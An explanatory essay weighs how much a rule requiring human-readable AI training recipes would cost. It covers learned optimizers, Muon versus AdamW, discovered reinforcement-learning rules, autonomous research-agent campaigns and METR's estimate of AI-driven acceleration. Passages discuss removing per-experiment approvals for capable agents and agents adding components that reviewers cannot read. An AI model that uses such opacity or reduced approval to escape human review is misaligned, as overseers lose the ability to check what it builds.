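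Training such a network means finding weights φ that make other networks learn quickly. Huang, Thérien and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization*, write the goal as

min over φ of E_τ [ Σₙ Lₙ(θₙ; φ, τ) ]

Here τ is a training task drawn at random, θₙ is the state of the small network after n training steps, and Lₙ is its loss at that point. An optimizer does well on this sum by reaching a low loss early and keeping it low.

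Passing gradients back through a long training run is unreliable, because they tend to explode or vanish. Both teams instead nudge the optimizer's weights by a random amount ε, train with φ + ε and with φ − ε, and compare the results. In its simplest form, the estimate of the gradient is

ε [L(φ + ε) − L(φ − ε)] / 2σ²

where σ² is the variance of the nudges. Suppose σ is 0.01 and a nudge of 0.01 to one weight gives a total loss of 40.0, while the opposite nudge gives 40.2. The estimate is −10, so the software raises the weight. In practice, the software nudges all the weights together and averages over many trials. It also updates φ after every 50 steps of the inner training run, since waiting for the run to end would waste computation.

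Moudgil and colleagues repeated this 100,000 times on tasks very different from language modelling. The networks classified images of clothes, digits and everyday objects, shrunk to 8 by 8 pixels, and each training run lasted at most 2,000 steps. The difficulty is that an optimizer has to work on models and run lengths far beyond those it was trained on. Small errors in its steps do little harm in a short run but accumulate over a long one.

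### VeLO and its successors

Luke Metz and colleagues at Google tried to solve this problem with scale. They trained their optimizer VeLO (2022) on thousands of tasks, which took 4,000 TPU-months (a TPU is an AI chip made by Google). Moudgil and colleagues put this at about ten times the computation used to train GPT-3. VeLO beat Adam, the basis of AdamW, on a wide variety of tasks. But it did not keep this advantage on models with more than about 600 million parameters, and on Atari games its performance leveled off well below AdamW's.

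This result fits poorly with a simple reading of the bitter lesson, because a great deal of computation produced an optimizer that did not scale. Celo2 took 4.5 GPU-hours to train and remained stable on a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, where it did better than both VeLO and AdamW. Moudgil and colleagues achieved this largely by having the network learn less. An earlier version, which also learned how the step size should change during training, failed on large tasks. In Celo2, people choose the learning rate, a fixed formula rescales the network's output, and Muon's procedure evens out how much the update matrix stretches different directions. AdamW updates the embeddings and other parameters that do not suit this treatment.

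One variant differs from Muon only in that the learned network supplies the matrix that Muon would take from momentum. On a language model with 124 million parameters, this variant finished with a loss of 3.3559, against 3.3564 for Muon. Zhou and colleagues' validation losses varied by 0.0085 between random seeds, which is far more than this difference, so the two are effectively tied. A company that had to use Muon instead would have lost nothing measurable in this test and would have saved memory, since Celo2 stores several extra averages for every parameter.

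Using more than eight hidden units did not help either. Moudgil and colleagues tried hidden layers with 4, 8, 16 and 32 units in a simpler version of Celo2 and got final losses of 4.13, 3.81, 3.86 and 3.87. Perhaps a good update rule is simple enough that eight units can represent it, in which case someone might find a formula that does the same. The larger networks may also have overfitted to the tiny images. The eight-unit network's weights would fit on one printed page, but a reviewer who read them still couldn't say what the rule does.

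Huang and colleagues made two changes to the training method. They saved the inner network at the point where its loss was lowest and often restarted from there, so that the optimizer trained more on the late stages where it tended to fail. They also had the learned optimizer begin by imitating AdamW or Muon, and gradually shifted the objective from imitation to low loss. The resulting version of Celo2 beat Muon on language models with 30 and 124 million parameters but lost to it at 1.3 billion. They acknowledge that their optimizers generalize to larger models less well than strong hand-designed ones, but they had little compute and attribute the problem to the narrow set of training tasks.

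Handling longer runs may be the easier half of the problem. *Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History* (2026) reports an optimizer that was trained on runs of only 160 steps and worked for 100,000 steps on language tasks not used in its training. So learned optimizers are improving quickly and may overtake Muon at large scale. But as of late 2026, the published pre-training results do not support the objection's first premise, that learned components beat hand-structured ones.

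### How much a better readable rule is worth

Large developers have recently switched optimizers, but the new one, Muon, is also readable. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, trained Kimi K2 with a variant of it. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes using Muon for most of the model because it made learning faster and more stable. The embeddings, the output layer and a few smaller parts were trained with AdamW.

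In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) list many new optimizers that supposedly train models twice as fast as AdamW. They suspected that the comparisons were unfair, and found that tuning the learning rate alone could double the speed of a widely copied AdamW recipe for a model with 100 million parameters. A new optimizer could therefore look twice as fast only because AdamW's learning rate had not been tuned.

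They tested AdamW and ten alternatives on models with between 0.1 and 1.2 billion parameters, tuning each optimizer separately. To measure a speedup, they fitted a curve to AdamW's results,

L(D) = αD^(−B) + β

where D is the number of training tokens and α, B and β are constants for a given model size. If Muon reaches some loss after 100 billion tokens and the curve gives 110 billion for AdamW, the speedup is 1.1. This is a compute multiplier if a step takes the same computation with both optimizers, which is roughly true when the software is efficient.

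No optimizer was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW. Muon and similar methods that work on whole matrices were about 1.3 times as fast on the smaller models, but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion parameters. At that size, Muon's model had a slightly lower loss than AdamW's but averaged 66.98 percent on benchmarks, against 67.15 percent for AdamW's. Lion, the optimizer that came from program search, was at most 5 percent slower than AdamW and sometimes a little faster, but it fell further behind as models grew. Its main advantage is that it needs less memory.

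Wen and colleagues extrapolated from their results that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters. This now looks too pessimistic. Khona and colleagues at NVIDIA trained models with up to 72 billion parameters and found that Muon reached a lower loss than AdamW. The largest model averaged 63.5 on coding with Muon and 59.0 with AdamW, although AdamW did better in mathematics, with 84.0 against 80.8. Muon also worked much better with very large batches, which let a developer spread a training run over more chips. The NVIDIA team did not tune each optimizer as thoroughly as Wen and colleagues did, so the exact margins are uncertain.

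The differences between well-tuned optimizers are modest in all of these experiments. If a learned optimizer eventually beat Muon by as much as Muon beats AdamW, a company whose review rule excluded it would give up a compute multiplier of perhaps 1.1 to 1.4. That would be a real loss, but much smaller than the advertised twofold gains.

Muon's effects, like Lion's, are hard to predict from its formula. In *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, Li, Gai and colleagues (2026) trained nearly 600 small models and then fine-tuned them (trained them further on a narrower task) in 29,000 runs. Muon always gave a lower pre-training loss than AdamW, but with enough pre-training data, the AdamW models were better after fine-tuning because they learned the new task while forgetting less of what they already knew. On one set of mathematics questions, this reversal occurred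 at 320 pre-training tokens per parameter for models with 30 million parameters and at 10 for models with 600 million.

### DeepMind's discovered reinforcement-learning rule

The evidence for the objection is much stronger in reinforcement learning. There, an update rule must assign credit for rewards to an agent's earlier actions. Hand-designed rules usually have the agent learn a value function, which predicts how much reward will follow from its current situation. The agent then favours actions that turn out better than predicted.

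In *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Oh, Hessel and colleagues (2020) asked whether a machine could find an alternative to such basic concepts. A larger team at Google DeepMind continued this work in *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Farquhar and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature*. They trained a neural network to act as the update rule. The network takes in what an agent did and what happened, and outputs targets for the agent's policy (how likely it is to take each action) and for a set of predictions. The researchers did not decide what the predictions should be about. A population of agents learned in many environments under this rule, and the researchers adjusted the network so that the agents would earn more reward.

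The first version, Disco57, was developed on 57 Atari games and outperformed every existing rule on them. *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026) gives its score as 13.86, on a scale where random play scores 0 and a human player scores 1. The score is an interquartile mean, which leaves out the highest and lowest quarters of the results so that a few extreme games cannot dominate. Because Disco57 was developed on these same games, its results on other games are more informative. It also worked on ProcGen, a set of games with randomly generated levels, on the survival game Crafter, and on NetHack, a complicated dungeon game. A second version, Disco103, was developed on a more varied set of environments and performed better.

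As the bitter lesson would predict, more computation and more varied experience produced a better rule. Oh and colleagues conclude that automated methods may eventually lead the design of such algorithms. They examined the predictions and found that some concerned large rewards in the near future, while others concerned how uncertain the agent's policy would be. These findings explain part of what the network does, but they do not make it readable, and a review rule would exclude it.

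The experiments used games, so they did not test whether a similar rule would improve the post-training of language models. They also compared the network with rules people had already designed, whereas the repaired third premise requires a comparison with the best readable rule.

### Five ways to find a rule

Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025) come closest to making that comparison in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* They took several parts of a reinforcement-learning algorithm that a network can replace and tried up to five ways of finding a replacement for each.

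In black-box learning, they trained a neural network directly, mostly with random nudges like those described above. They also trained a second network, the same size or smaller, to imitate the first. In symbolic distillation, a search program looked for a formula that gave nearly the same outputs as the network. They also gave the language model o3-mini a hand-designed rule and asked it to propose improved code after seeing how its earlier proposals had performed.

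Most of the rules were developed on either Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, or four miniature Atari games. The researchers then tested them on other simulated robots, a pole-balancing task and a survival game.

| Component | Inputs | Formula fitted to the network | Rule from the language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| LPO, a penalty on large policy changes | 7, built from 2 quantities | About as good as the network | Worse in familiar environments, best in new ones |
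| A simple optimizer | 8 | Poor, with invalid numbers in some new environments | Best overall |
| OPEN, a more elaborate optimizer | 20 | Failed | Failed |
| OPEN with a memory of earlier steps | 20 at each step | Not attempted | Better than the network in new environments |
| LPG, the 2020 forerunner of DeepMind's rule | 19 at each step | Not attempted | Not attempted |

OPEN's extra inputs include how far training has progressed, how deep in the network a parameter lies and how inactive the neuron it feeds has become. With so many inputs, the formula search produced rules that were almost constant. One of them, printed in full in the paper, uses only two of the 20 inputs: the size of one momentum average and a random number. It does not use the gradient's direction, so it moves every parameter the same way by nearly the same amount. Because the rule is readable, a reviewer would see within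 a minute that it cannot work.

The two components with a memory were even harder to imitate with a formula, because the search would need the inputs from about 20 successive steps, or more than 380 variables, and the number of possible formulas grows exponentially with their length. The language model could not succeed with LPG because LPG's predictions, like those of DeepMind's later rule, have no fixed meaning, and no existing hand-designed rule could serve as a starting point.

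Goldie and colleagues summarize the five approaches as follows. "Samples" means the amount of experience in the environments that each one needs.

| Approach | Samples | Time to find a rule | Interpretability | Scalability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box learning | High | Slow | Bad | Best |
| Imitation by a network of the same size | No extra | Slow | Bad | Good |
| Imitation by a smaller network | No extra | Medium | Bad | Good |
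| Symbolic distillation | No extra | Medium to slow | Medium | Bad |
| Language-model proposals | Low | Fast | Good | Medium |

The imitation methods need no extra experience, but they do need a finished black-box network to imitate. The interpretability ratings are the researchers' own judgment. They rate the fitted formulas only as medium because these are full of unexplained constants. One version of the LPO formula, for example, includes the hyperbolic tangent of −0.19. The language model's rules came with names and comments. Its penalty for LPO on the Ant robot comes to

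|A| (|log r| − ε)²

where r is the new probability of an action divided by the old one, and the advantage A measures how much better the action turned out than expected. The penalty applies only when the policy has moved further than ε in the direction that A favours. Suppose an action with A = 2 becomes one and a half times as likely, and ε is 0.2. The penalty is 2 × (0.405 − 0.2)², or about 0.08.

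### What the comparison says about the third premise

The OPEN results support the revised premise that some of the best components have no short, readable form. The network could use all 20 inputs, but both methods that produce readable rules failed. Goldie and colleagues conclude that black-box learning is practically the only way to find rules that use many inputs.

But the failures may be due to weak searches. The formulas could have at most 60 parts. The language model was o3-mini, released in early 2025, and many of its proposals for OPEN produced errors when the researchers ran them. Models in late 2026 are far better at writing research code and might not fail in the same way. Because of cost, the researchers also trained each black-box rule only once and did little tuning, so some of the networks were probably worse than they could have been.

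The results on new environments are more encouraging for a review rule, because the language model's rules did best there for three of the four components it attempted. This matters more than a high score on familiar tasks, since a training recipe is always applied to a new case, either a larger model or different data. The comparison somewhat favors the language model, because the researchers tuned its optimizers' learning rate for each environment. Its best rule for the version of OPEN with a memory was also very similar to Adam, so in that case a slightly edited human design beat a network that had overfit to its training games.

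Being a readable formula did not in itself make an update rule generalize better, contrary to what Chen and colleagues suggested when they introduced Lion. Symbolic distillation produced rules that people could read, but those rules rarely improved on the networks they imitated.

### A network rewritten as a formula

People have managed to turn one of these networks into a good formula by hand. Chris Lu and colleagues, who introduced LPO in 2022, examined how its penalty depended on r and A. The network's behaviour comes down to those two quantities, so they could plot it as a surface and look for patterns. They then wrote a rule with the same main features, which they called Discovered Policy Optimisation. For actions that turned out better than expected, its penalty is

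max(0, (r − 1)A − 2 tanh((r − 1)A / 2))

and a similar expression with log r covers the others. An action with A = 2 that becomes one and a half times as likely gets a penalty of 0.08, but if it becomes three times as likely, the penalty is 2.07. Small changes are therefore almost free, while large ones are expensive. On simulated robots, the formula performed about as well as the network, including in environments where the network had not trained.

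A developer under a review rule could do the same by using an opaque network to learn what a good update rule does, then putting a readable version into the recipe. This should often work when a rule has few inputs, by the argument from many near-equal models. DeepMind's rule is a much harder case because it responds to whole sequences of events and to predictions whose meaning people did not choose, so nobody can plot it as a surface. Researchers could still use the parts they understand, for example by adding a prediction of large upcoming rewards to a hand-written rule, and then measure how much of the network's advantage the new rule keeps.

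## What AI research agents change when they improve a recipe

The objection's second premise is that the gains from AI-driven research come largely from learned and searched components. Research agents are AI systems that propose, code, run and interpret training experiments. They try many changes and keep those that score best. Anything found that way counts as searched, so the premise, taken literally, is almost bound to be true of them. But the repaired third premise is about components with no short readable form, so the two premises connect only if the second means that the gains come largely from components people cannot read. The published experiments are mostly evidence against this stronger claim. Agents have improved recipes by making changes that a human engineer might have made, and the result is ordinary code.

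### Nearly 1,200 trials without a human decision

In *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes*, Ning, Li and colleagues (2026) set language-model agents to work on three public training recipes. In each trial, an agent wrote down a hypothesis, edited the code and submitted it. A separate program, which the agent could not alter, measured the result and recorded the score or the reason for failure. The next agent read a selection of these records before making its own proposal. People set up the tasks and gave each agent a speciality, such as architecture or data. Once the search began, they did not choose proposals, edit recipes or repair failed trials.

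| Task | Main limit | Trials | Improvements | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter Golf: predict web text with a tiny language model | 16 megabytes for code and model, ten minutes of training on eight chips | 900 | 36 | Prediction error down 0.81% |
| NanoChat-D12: pre-train a small language model | Fixed training budget | 200 | 5 | Benchmark score up 38.7% |
| CIFAR-10 Airbench96: train an image classifier quickly | At least 96% accuracy | 97 | 4 | Training time down 4.59% |

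Only 45 of the 1,197 trials improved on the best recipe so far. Another 592 ran properly but did no better, and the rest crashed or exceeded a limit.

The three percentages are not comparable because the starting points differed. In Parameter Golf, the agents began with a leading entry from a public competition, so even a gain of 0.81 percent was hard to find. The NanoChat recipe had much more room for improvement. An agent specializing in system performance noticed that the attention mechanism, which lets the model relate each token to earlier ones, was using a slow routine, and changed the attention pattern so that all 12 layers could use a faster one. Later agents used the time saved to train on more text, raising the target ratio of tokens to parameters from 12 to 100 and then to 130. One increase in training text accounted for more than half of the total gain. The starting recipe had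 evidently made poor use of the chips, and a good performance engineer would probably have found the same fix.

The image-classification agents also made recognizable engineering changes. They removed accuracy checks used only for logging, shortened the training schedule and raised the learning rate. One version finished in 25.17 seconds but fell just short of 96 percent accuracy. Ten trials later, an agent recovered the accuracy by speeding up the warm-up, the opening phase in which the learning rate rises. The final recipe took 25.15 seconds, down from 26.36.

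To test whether the agents learned from earlier results, Ning and colleagues repeated 200 trials of Parameter Golf without the shared history. These agents still knew the best score so far, but not what others had tried. They found three improvements, compared with 16 for agents with the history, and lowered the error by 0.33 percent instead of 0.73 percent. Their last 125 trials produced no improvement. They also repeatedly exceeded the time allowed for evaluation, in 61.5 percent of trials compared with 19 percent for agents with the history.

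The agents needed far fewer trials than the search that produced Lion through random program edits, because they used what they had read and measured to decide what to try. Their changes also came with a written hypothesis, which may not be the true reason a change works but which a reviewer can test. Reviewers could also examine the resulting logs.

The agents changed the structure of recipes as well as their numerical settings. Submissions in the architecture category made up 157 of the 1,197 trials, or 13.1 percent, including failures. Ning and colleagues treat this as a lower bound on structural changes, since specialists in other areas sometimes rewrote the program too, as in the attention example. But they say the agents combined and transferred known techniques, and proposed nothing as new as the original Transformer, the architecture behind most current language models. They cite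 an earlier benchmark, MLGym-Bench, on which agents' gains often came from better hyperparameters, the most readable part of a recipe, rather than from new algorithms or architectures.

### Post-training a model for $12,000

A larger experiment gave agents control over nearly all of post-training. *Athanor* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that researchers at the Chinese technology company ByteDance built with university researchers. Four copies of Claude Opus 5.5, each with eight GPUs, worked as a team for 104 hours. They started from Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with 4 billion parameters and no post-training. Their only goal was to raise its average score on six tests covering mathematics, logic, code, knowledge, instruction-following and multi-step action. They could use public datasets and the outputs of models they had trained, but could not call or download any other model.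 People gave them no research advice.

The campaign cost about $11,800, with $10,800 spent on GPU time and $1,074 on the agents' own inference. The researchers then scored the result on a second set of tests, which had been hidden from the agents, and compared it with versions of the same model post-trained by its developer, the Qwen team.

| Model | Development tests | Held-out tests |
|---|---|---|
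| Base model | 15.9 | 9.2 |
| Agents' model | 67.3 | 48.2 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 66.5 | 47.9 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 | 80.5 | 63.0 |

The agents' model and the Instruct model are effectively tied. With long answers allowed, as in the table, none of the differences between them is statistically distinguishable from zero. Under the tighter length limits used during the campaign, the Instruct model scored slightly higher, by 66.4 to 66.1 on the development tests and 48.0 to 46.7 on the held-out tests, but the latter gap is not statistically distinguishable from zero either.

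The tie also depends on how much each skill counts in the average. The agents' model was much better at multi-step action and worse at logic and mathematics. If multi-step action were left out of the average, the agents' model would have trailed by about 4 points under the tighter limits. The developer's reasoning model, Thinking-2507, was far ahead of both. Much of the public data also consisted of answers from stronger models, so the agents' model benefited from those models even though the agents could not call them. Still, in four days of unsupervised work, the agents produced a model that matched a professional release on average, and nothing like that had been possible a year or two earlier.

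### Known methods in a new order

The recipe had four main stages, and Zhou and colleagues describe each as a known method. The scores below are for the final model's best ancestor at each stage, under the campaign's limits.

| Stage | What the agents did | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Trained the base model on worked examples | 49.7 |
| Reinforcement learning | Rewarded answers that passed automatic checks | 61.7 |
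| Merging | Combined the parameters of several agents' models | 65.5 |
| Self-distillation | Trained the model on its own shortest correct answers | 66.1 |

The agents chose the order and corrected problems that came up. One agent noticed that its fine-tuned model often got stuck repeating itself when it always chose the most probable next token, as it did on five of the six evaluation tests. Reinforcement learning had not fixed this because it trained on randomly sampled answers, which rarely loop. The agent therefore had the model generate a quarter of the training answers by always choosing the most probable token. Looping answers then appeared during training and earned no reward, so the model learned to avoid them. On a small validation set, loops fell from 86 to 18. The main score rose from 49.7 to 57.3, partly because of a rebuilt set of training problems. The other agents soon copied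 the change.

A reviewer could read this change in a few minutes, follow the reason for it and check the counts. The change is both readable and explained, unlike Lion when Google first used it.

The merging stage is easy to read but harder to explain. After averaging several models, one agent moved the parameters further from those of the base model:

w = w_base + f (w_merged − w_base)

Setting f = 1 gives the merged model back. The agent used values between 1.2 and 1.3, which improved logic but reduced knowledge somewhat. If a parameter was 0.50 in the base model and 0.60 in the merged one, f = 1.2 moves it to 0.62. The arithmetic is simple, but the agents had no better reason for choosing 1.2 than its test score. In this respect, 1.2 resembles the 30.6 percent share of code in Poolside's mixture.

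The agents' search was also narrow. Within an hour, all four had chosen the same public collection of reasoning examples as their main source, and it made up 76 to 87 percent of the public data in each agent's first mixture. They looked at 43 of the 447 available datasets and used 27. No agent compared the main collection with another source under otherwise identical conditions. On the second day, one agent tried to address this lack of variety by training a new model on other data, but the model scored about 55 when the team's best was near 62, so the agent dropped it.

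Zhou and colleagues think this convergence helps explain why progress slowed. The score reached 60 within the first day, at a cost of about $2,400, and the last six points cost about $8,000 more. The four agents were copies of one model and started with the same ideas about what usually works. Those ideas came largely from human research, so the resulting recipe unsurprisingly looks like something a human team might have written.

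The agents' code was readable, but they rarely verified that the answers in their data were correct. They inspected formats, lengths and difficulty, and dropped 1,093 instruction examples that the automatic checks could not score. One agent noticed that some of the supposedly correct answers looked like noise and planned a filter to remove them, but never ran it. A reviewer who read only the recipe would see the name of a respectable public dataset and might miss the problem too.

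### Forms, approvals and the bitter lesson

*Athanor* cites the bitter lesson as a reason not to supervise research too closely. Earlier versions of the system had a central scheduler and required a form for each recipe and an approval for each experiment. In Zhou and colleagues' experience, these features "constrained stronger agents more than they helped them", so the team removed them and built no research procedure into the agents. Between campaigns, the team now looks for things that slowed the agents down, such as confusing commands, and improves the tools.

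This is the most relevant account available of how approvals affect capable agents, but it is the builders' impression, not a controlled test. It also covers three features together, so the scheduler may have done more harm than the approvals. Zhou and colleagues still kept the agents from leaving their sandbox, changing the evaluator or seeing the held-out tests. The researchers present these restrictions as necessary for a trustworthy result.

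Controlled comparisons with other agents gave the opposite result. In *AutoTrainess*, Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026) gave agents human-written procedures for post-training. The agents had to state the goal of each experiment, check their data before training, use one fixed training program, evaluate the model in a standard way and fill in a log entry afterwards. The data check could approve a dataset or send it back for more work. This is fairly close to requiring a form for each recipe and an approval for each experiment, except that the agent ran the checks itself and never waited for a person.

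Yu and colleagues tested the procedures on PostTrainBench, where an agent has ten hours and one GPU to improve a small model on a particular benchmark.

| Agent | Without procedures | With procedures |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 in Codex | 23.21 | 26.94 |
| GPT-5.4 in OpenCode | 19.71 | 23.35 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash in OpenCode | 12.13 | 19.58 |

Codex and OpenCode are programs that let a language model write and run code. In further tests on one of the small models, removing the planning and logging procedures lowered the score from 32.6 with all the procedures to 24.1, so planning and logging can help an agent keep track of a long project.

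Both accounts may be right. In OpenCode, the procedures added 7.5 points for DeepSeek-V4-Flash but only 3.6 for GPT-5.4, the stronger agent. If the benefit keeps shrinking as agents improve, the procedures could stop helping a model like Opus 5.5 or even make its results worse. But two agents are too few to establish a trend, and a four-day team project may need different support from a ten-hour task.

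Ning and colleagues also found some value in human-imposed structure. In 200 trials of Parameter Golf, ten agents with assigned specialities found 16 improvements and lowered the error by 0.73 percent, compared with 10 improvements and 0.60 percent for ten agents with identical instructions.

Approving every experiment is much more intrusive than a review rule. The Athanor agents submitted 500 jobs, or one every twelve and a half minutes, day and night. A review rule would apply only to the recipe for the next model.

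But that distinction is harder to apply in post-training. In pre-training, a developer can search with small proxy runs, then stop for a review before the big run. The Athanor agents searched on the model they were improving, and each stage started from the output of an earlier one, so the final recipe and the final model were ready at the same time. To comply with a strict review rule, a developer would have to treat the whole campaign as a trial run, let people read the recipe, and then train the model again from the base.

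### Faster code and better-chosen experiments

Some of the improvements agents make leave the recipe itself almost unchanged. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, uses language models to propose changes to a program and automatic tests to select among them. It sped up an important matrix-multiplication routine used to train Google's Gemini models by 23 percent, which cut their total training time by about 1 percent. The change concerned how the chips divided up a calculation. Ning and colleagues point out that AlphaEvolve works on algorithms and infrastructure, not full training recipes.

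Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a similar test that the company runs on each new model. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make it run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview was making it about 52 times as fast. A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

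These numbers don't carry over to whole training runs. The test uses a small program with a lot of room for improvement, whereas engineers have already heavily tuned the code for commercial models. People also fixed the goal and the measure of success in advance. The test does show that agents can produce very large gains without learning any new component. Heavily optimized code can be hard to follow, but here a reviewer could read the slow original and check that the fast version gives the same results.

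Anthropic counts code as good only if it works and another engineer can understand it and build on it. By this standard, many of its staff thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026, though not all agreed. These are opinions from the company that sells Claude, but nothing in them suggests that better agents write less readable code. Anthropic's concern about human review is the volume of code.

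Agents can also improve a recipe by choosing better experiments. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measure what they call experimental research taste. They give a model a fixed research problem and record how much computation it uses on successive experiments before it reaches a given score. By this measure, a model that needs half as much computation as a human expert has twice the expert's taste. The benchmark has eight open-ended AI research tasks. A total of 24 human experts took part, and the standard for each task is the best attempt by any expert who worked on it.

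Jaffe and Sherburn tested 20 models released between 2023 and 2026. They estimate that the efficiency of leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.7 to 5 months. Before that, it doubled every 14 months.

Better taste in choosing experiments speeds up research regardless of what form the solution takes. If an agent finds the right learning rate in three experiments instead of the seven a person needs, the result is still one readable number. Outsiders cannot check what form the winning solutions took in Jaffe and Sherburn's tasks, because the tasks are kept secret to prevent models from training on them.

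### What METR found at Anthropic

All of these experiments are small compared with the research at a leading AI company. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had unusually good access to such research during eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026. Its staff interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computation, staffing and the use of AI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's main conclusion that, on well-specified tasks, Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR considered this estimate highly uncertain and would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3.

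The public part of the case relies on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. The index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. But Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other companies.

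METR tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. On a simple reading, if the pace went from 1 to 2, AI contributed 0.8 of the increase and other factors 0.2. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause.

Outsiders cannot check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to protect confidential information that could help other developers. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that the redactions include METR's reasons for giving AI most of the credit.

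Cotra also works out what a doubling would require. Capability depends on the computation used in training and on compute multipliers from better methods. If computation grows no faster than before, better methods have to supply all the extra progress. Suppose that computation and better methods each used to contribute one unit of progress per year. For the total to double from two units to four while computation still contributes one, better methods must contribute three, so they would have to improve three times as fast. If better methods had contributed two of every three units, they would need to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra settles on a range of roughly 2 to 3 times as fast.

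Better methods also depend on experiments, and the supply of computation for them has not sped up in the same way. Cotra estimates that AI would have to make researchers' work about 10 times as fast to compensate. Anthropic staff informally report a similar speedup of about 12 times, although people often misjudge how much a tool helps them.

AI agents could speed up progress by making research faster, without adding components that people can't read. If researchers and their agents can write, test and discard ideas ten times as fast, they can double the pace of progress with the same kinds of recipe as before. Bot Mutiny also reports METR's finding that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training, though researchers described early signs of them. People were still involved in the most important decisions at that stage.

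We can't tell from a twofold speedup what form the improvements took, and METR published no breakdown by training stage. The redacted material included estimates of algorithmic progress, which might have shown where the gains came from. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the redactions also covered the analysis of bottlenecks. Anthropic may be using learned data filters or optimizers that no paper describes, and its agents may have helped build them.

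### Why agents could still build unreadable components

The published evidence weakens the second premise in the form the objection relies on, because most of the agents' known gains are code edits that a qualified person could read. It does not refute the premise, partly because agents had little opportunity in the experiments to build anything opaque. A Parameter Golf trial had eight GPUs for ten minutes, or 1.3 GPU-hours. Celo2, a learned optimizer that takes relatively little compute to train, still needed 4.5 GPU-hours, and DataRater needed far more. An agent could not have built either from scratch during such a trial.

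The Athanor agents had more than 3,000 GPU-hours, enough for a small learned optimizer or document scorer, but their final recipe contains neither. They may have judged correctly that known methods would give quicker gains, or they may have followed the same habits that led all four to choose the same dataset. A company that expects to train many large models could spend more on a component that takes longer to produce gains.

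Results on small tasks can also fail at full scale. Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents the open research problem of how a weak model can supervise a stronger one. The score was how much of the performance gap they closed between the weak supervisor and the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 percent of the gap in a week. The agents designed all their own experiments and closed 97 percent, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computation, but the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. Readable fixes may be plentiful in small, poorly tuned recipes and scarce in large ones because engineers have already found most of them. If so, agents would have more reason to try learned components.

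Building a learned document scorer or optimizer would not require a scientific breakthrough, since the training methods are public. An agent could add one to a recipe with an ordinary code edit. A reviewer could read all of the code that specifies how to train a scorer, but no one could read the billions of decisions the trained scorer would make. Agents are also getting better at finding out whether such a component is worth building. If their efficiency with experiments kept doubling every three months, it would be 16 times as high after a year, and an agent could test many ideas that are impractical to explore today.

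## How much a review requirement would cost

A review rule could slow a developer down by excluding components that nobody can read and by making every permitted recipe wait for a reviewer. Faster reviewers would shorten the wait, but the unreadable components would still be excluded.

### Converting a missing component into months

A developer who gives up a component with a compute multiplier of m needs m times as much computation to get the same result. Alternatively, the developer can wait for other improvements to make up the difference. If better methods make training g times as efficient each year, then after t years they have made it gᵗ times as efficient. The developer has made up the loss when gᵗ = m, which gives

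t = ln(m) / ln(g)

where ln is the natural logarithm. A rival who kept the component will have moved on in the meantime, so the developer stays t years behind.

Ho and colleagues (2025) estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that efficiency grows about sixfold a year. At that rate, giving up an efficiency multiplier of 1.1 is equivalent to a delay of about 19 days. But the growth rate is uncertain. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) reconstruct a rate of only 2.1-fold a year for pre-training between 2012 and 2023 in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, while Davidson (2026) mentions rumours of tenfold yearly gains inside AI companies in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*.

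| Yearly growth in efficiency | Delay for m = 1.1 | Delay for m = 1.5 | Delay for m = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1-fold | 47 days | 6.6 months | 11.2 months |
| 6-fold | 19 days | 2.7 months | 4.6 months |
| 10-fold | 15 days | 2.1 months | 3.6 months |

The same missing component costs less time when progress is fast, because other improvements replace it sooner.

The formula roughly estimates the delay from losing the components most likely to fail a review rule. Suppose a learned optimizer eventually beats Muon by as much as Muon beats AdamW, a multiplier of 1.1 to 1.4. At sixfold growth, doing without it would set a developer back by 19 days to 2.3 months. DataRater's largest net saving, a multiplier of about 1.9, corresponds to 4.3 months. The Apple experiments implied a multiplier of about 2.6 for adding a classifier to rule-based filters, or 6.4 months. A developer who lost both that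 classifier and the better optimizer would be up to nearly nine months behind if their gains multiply.

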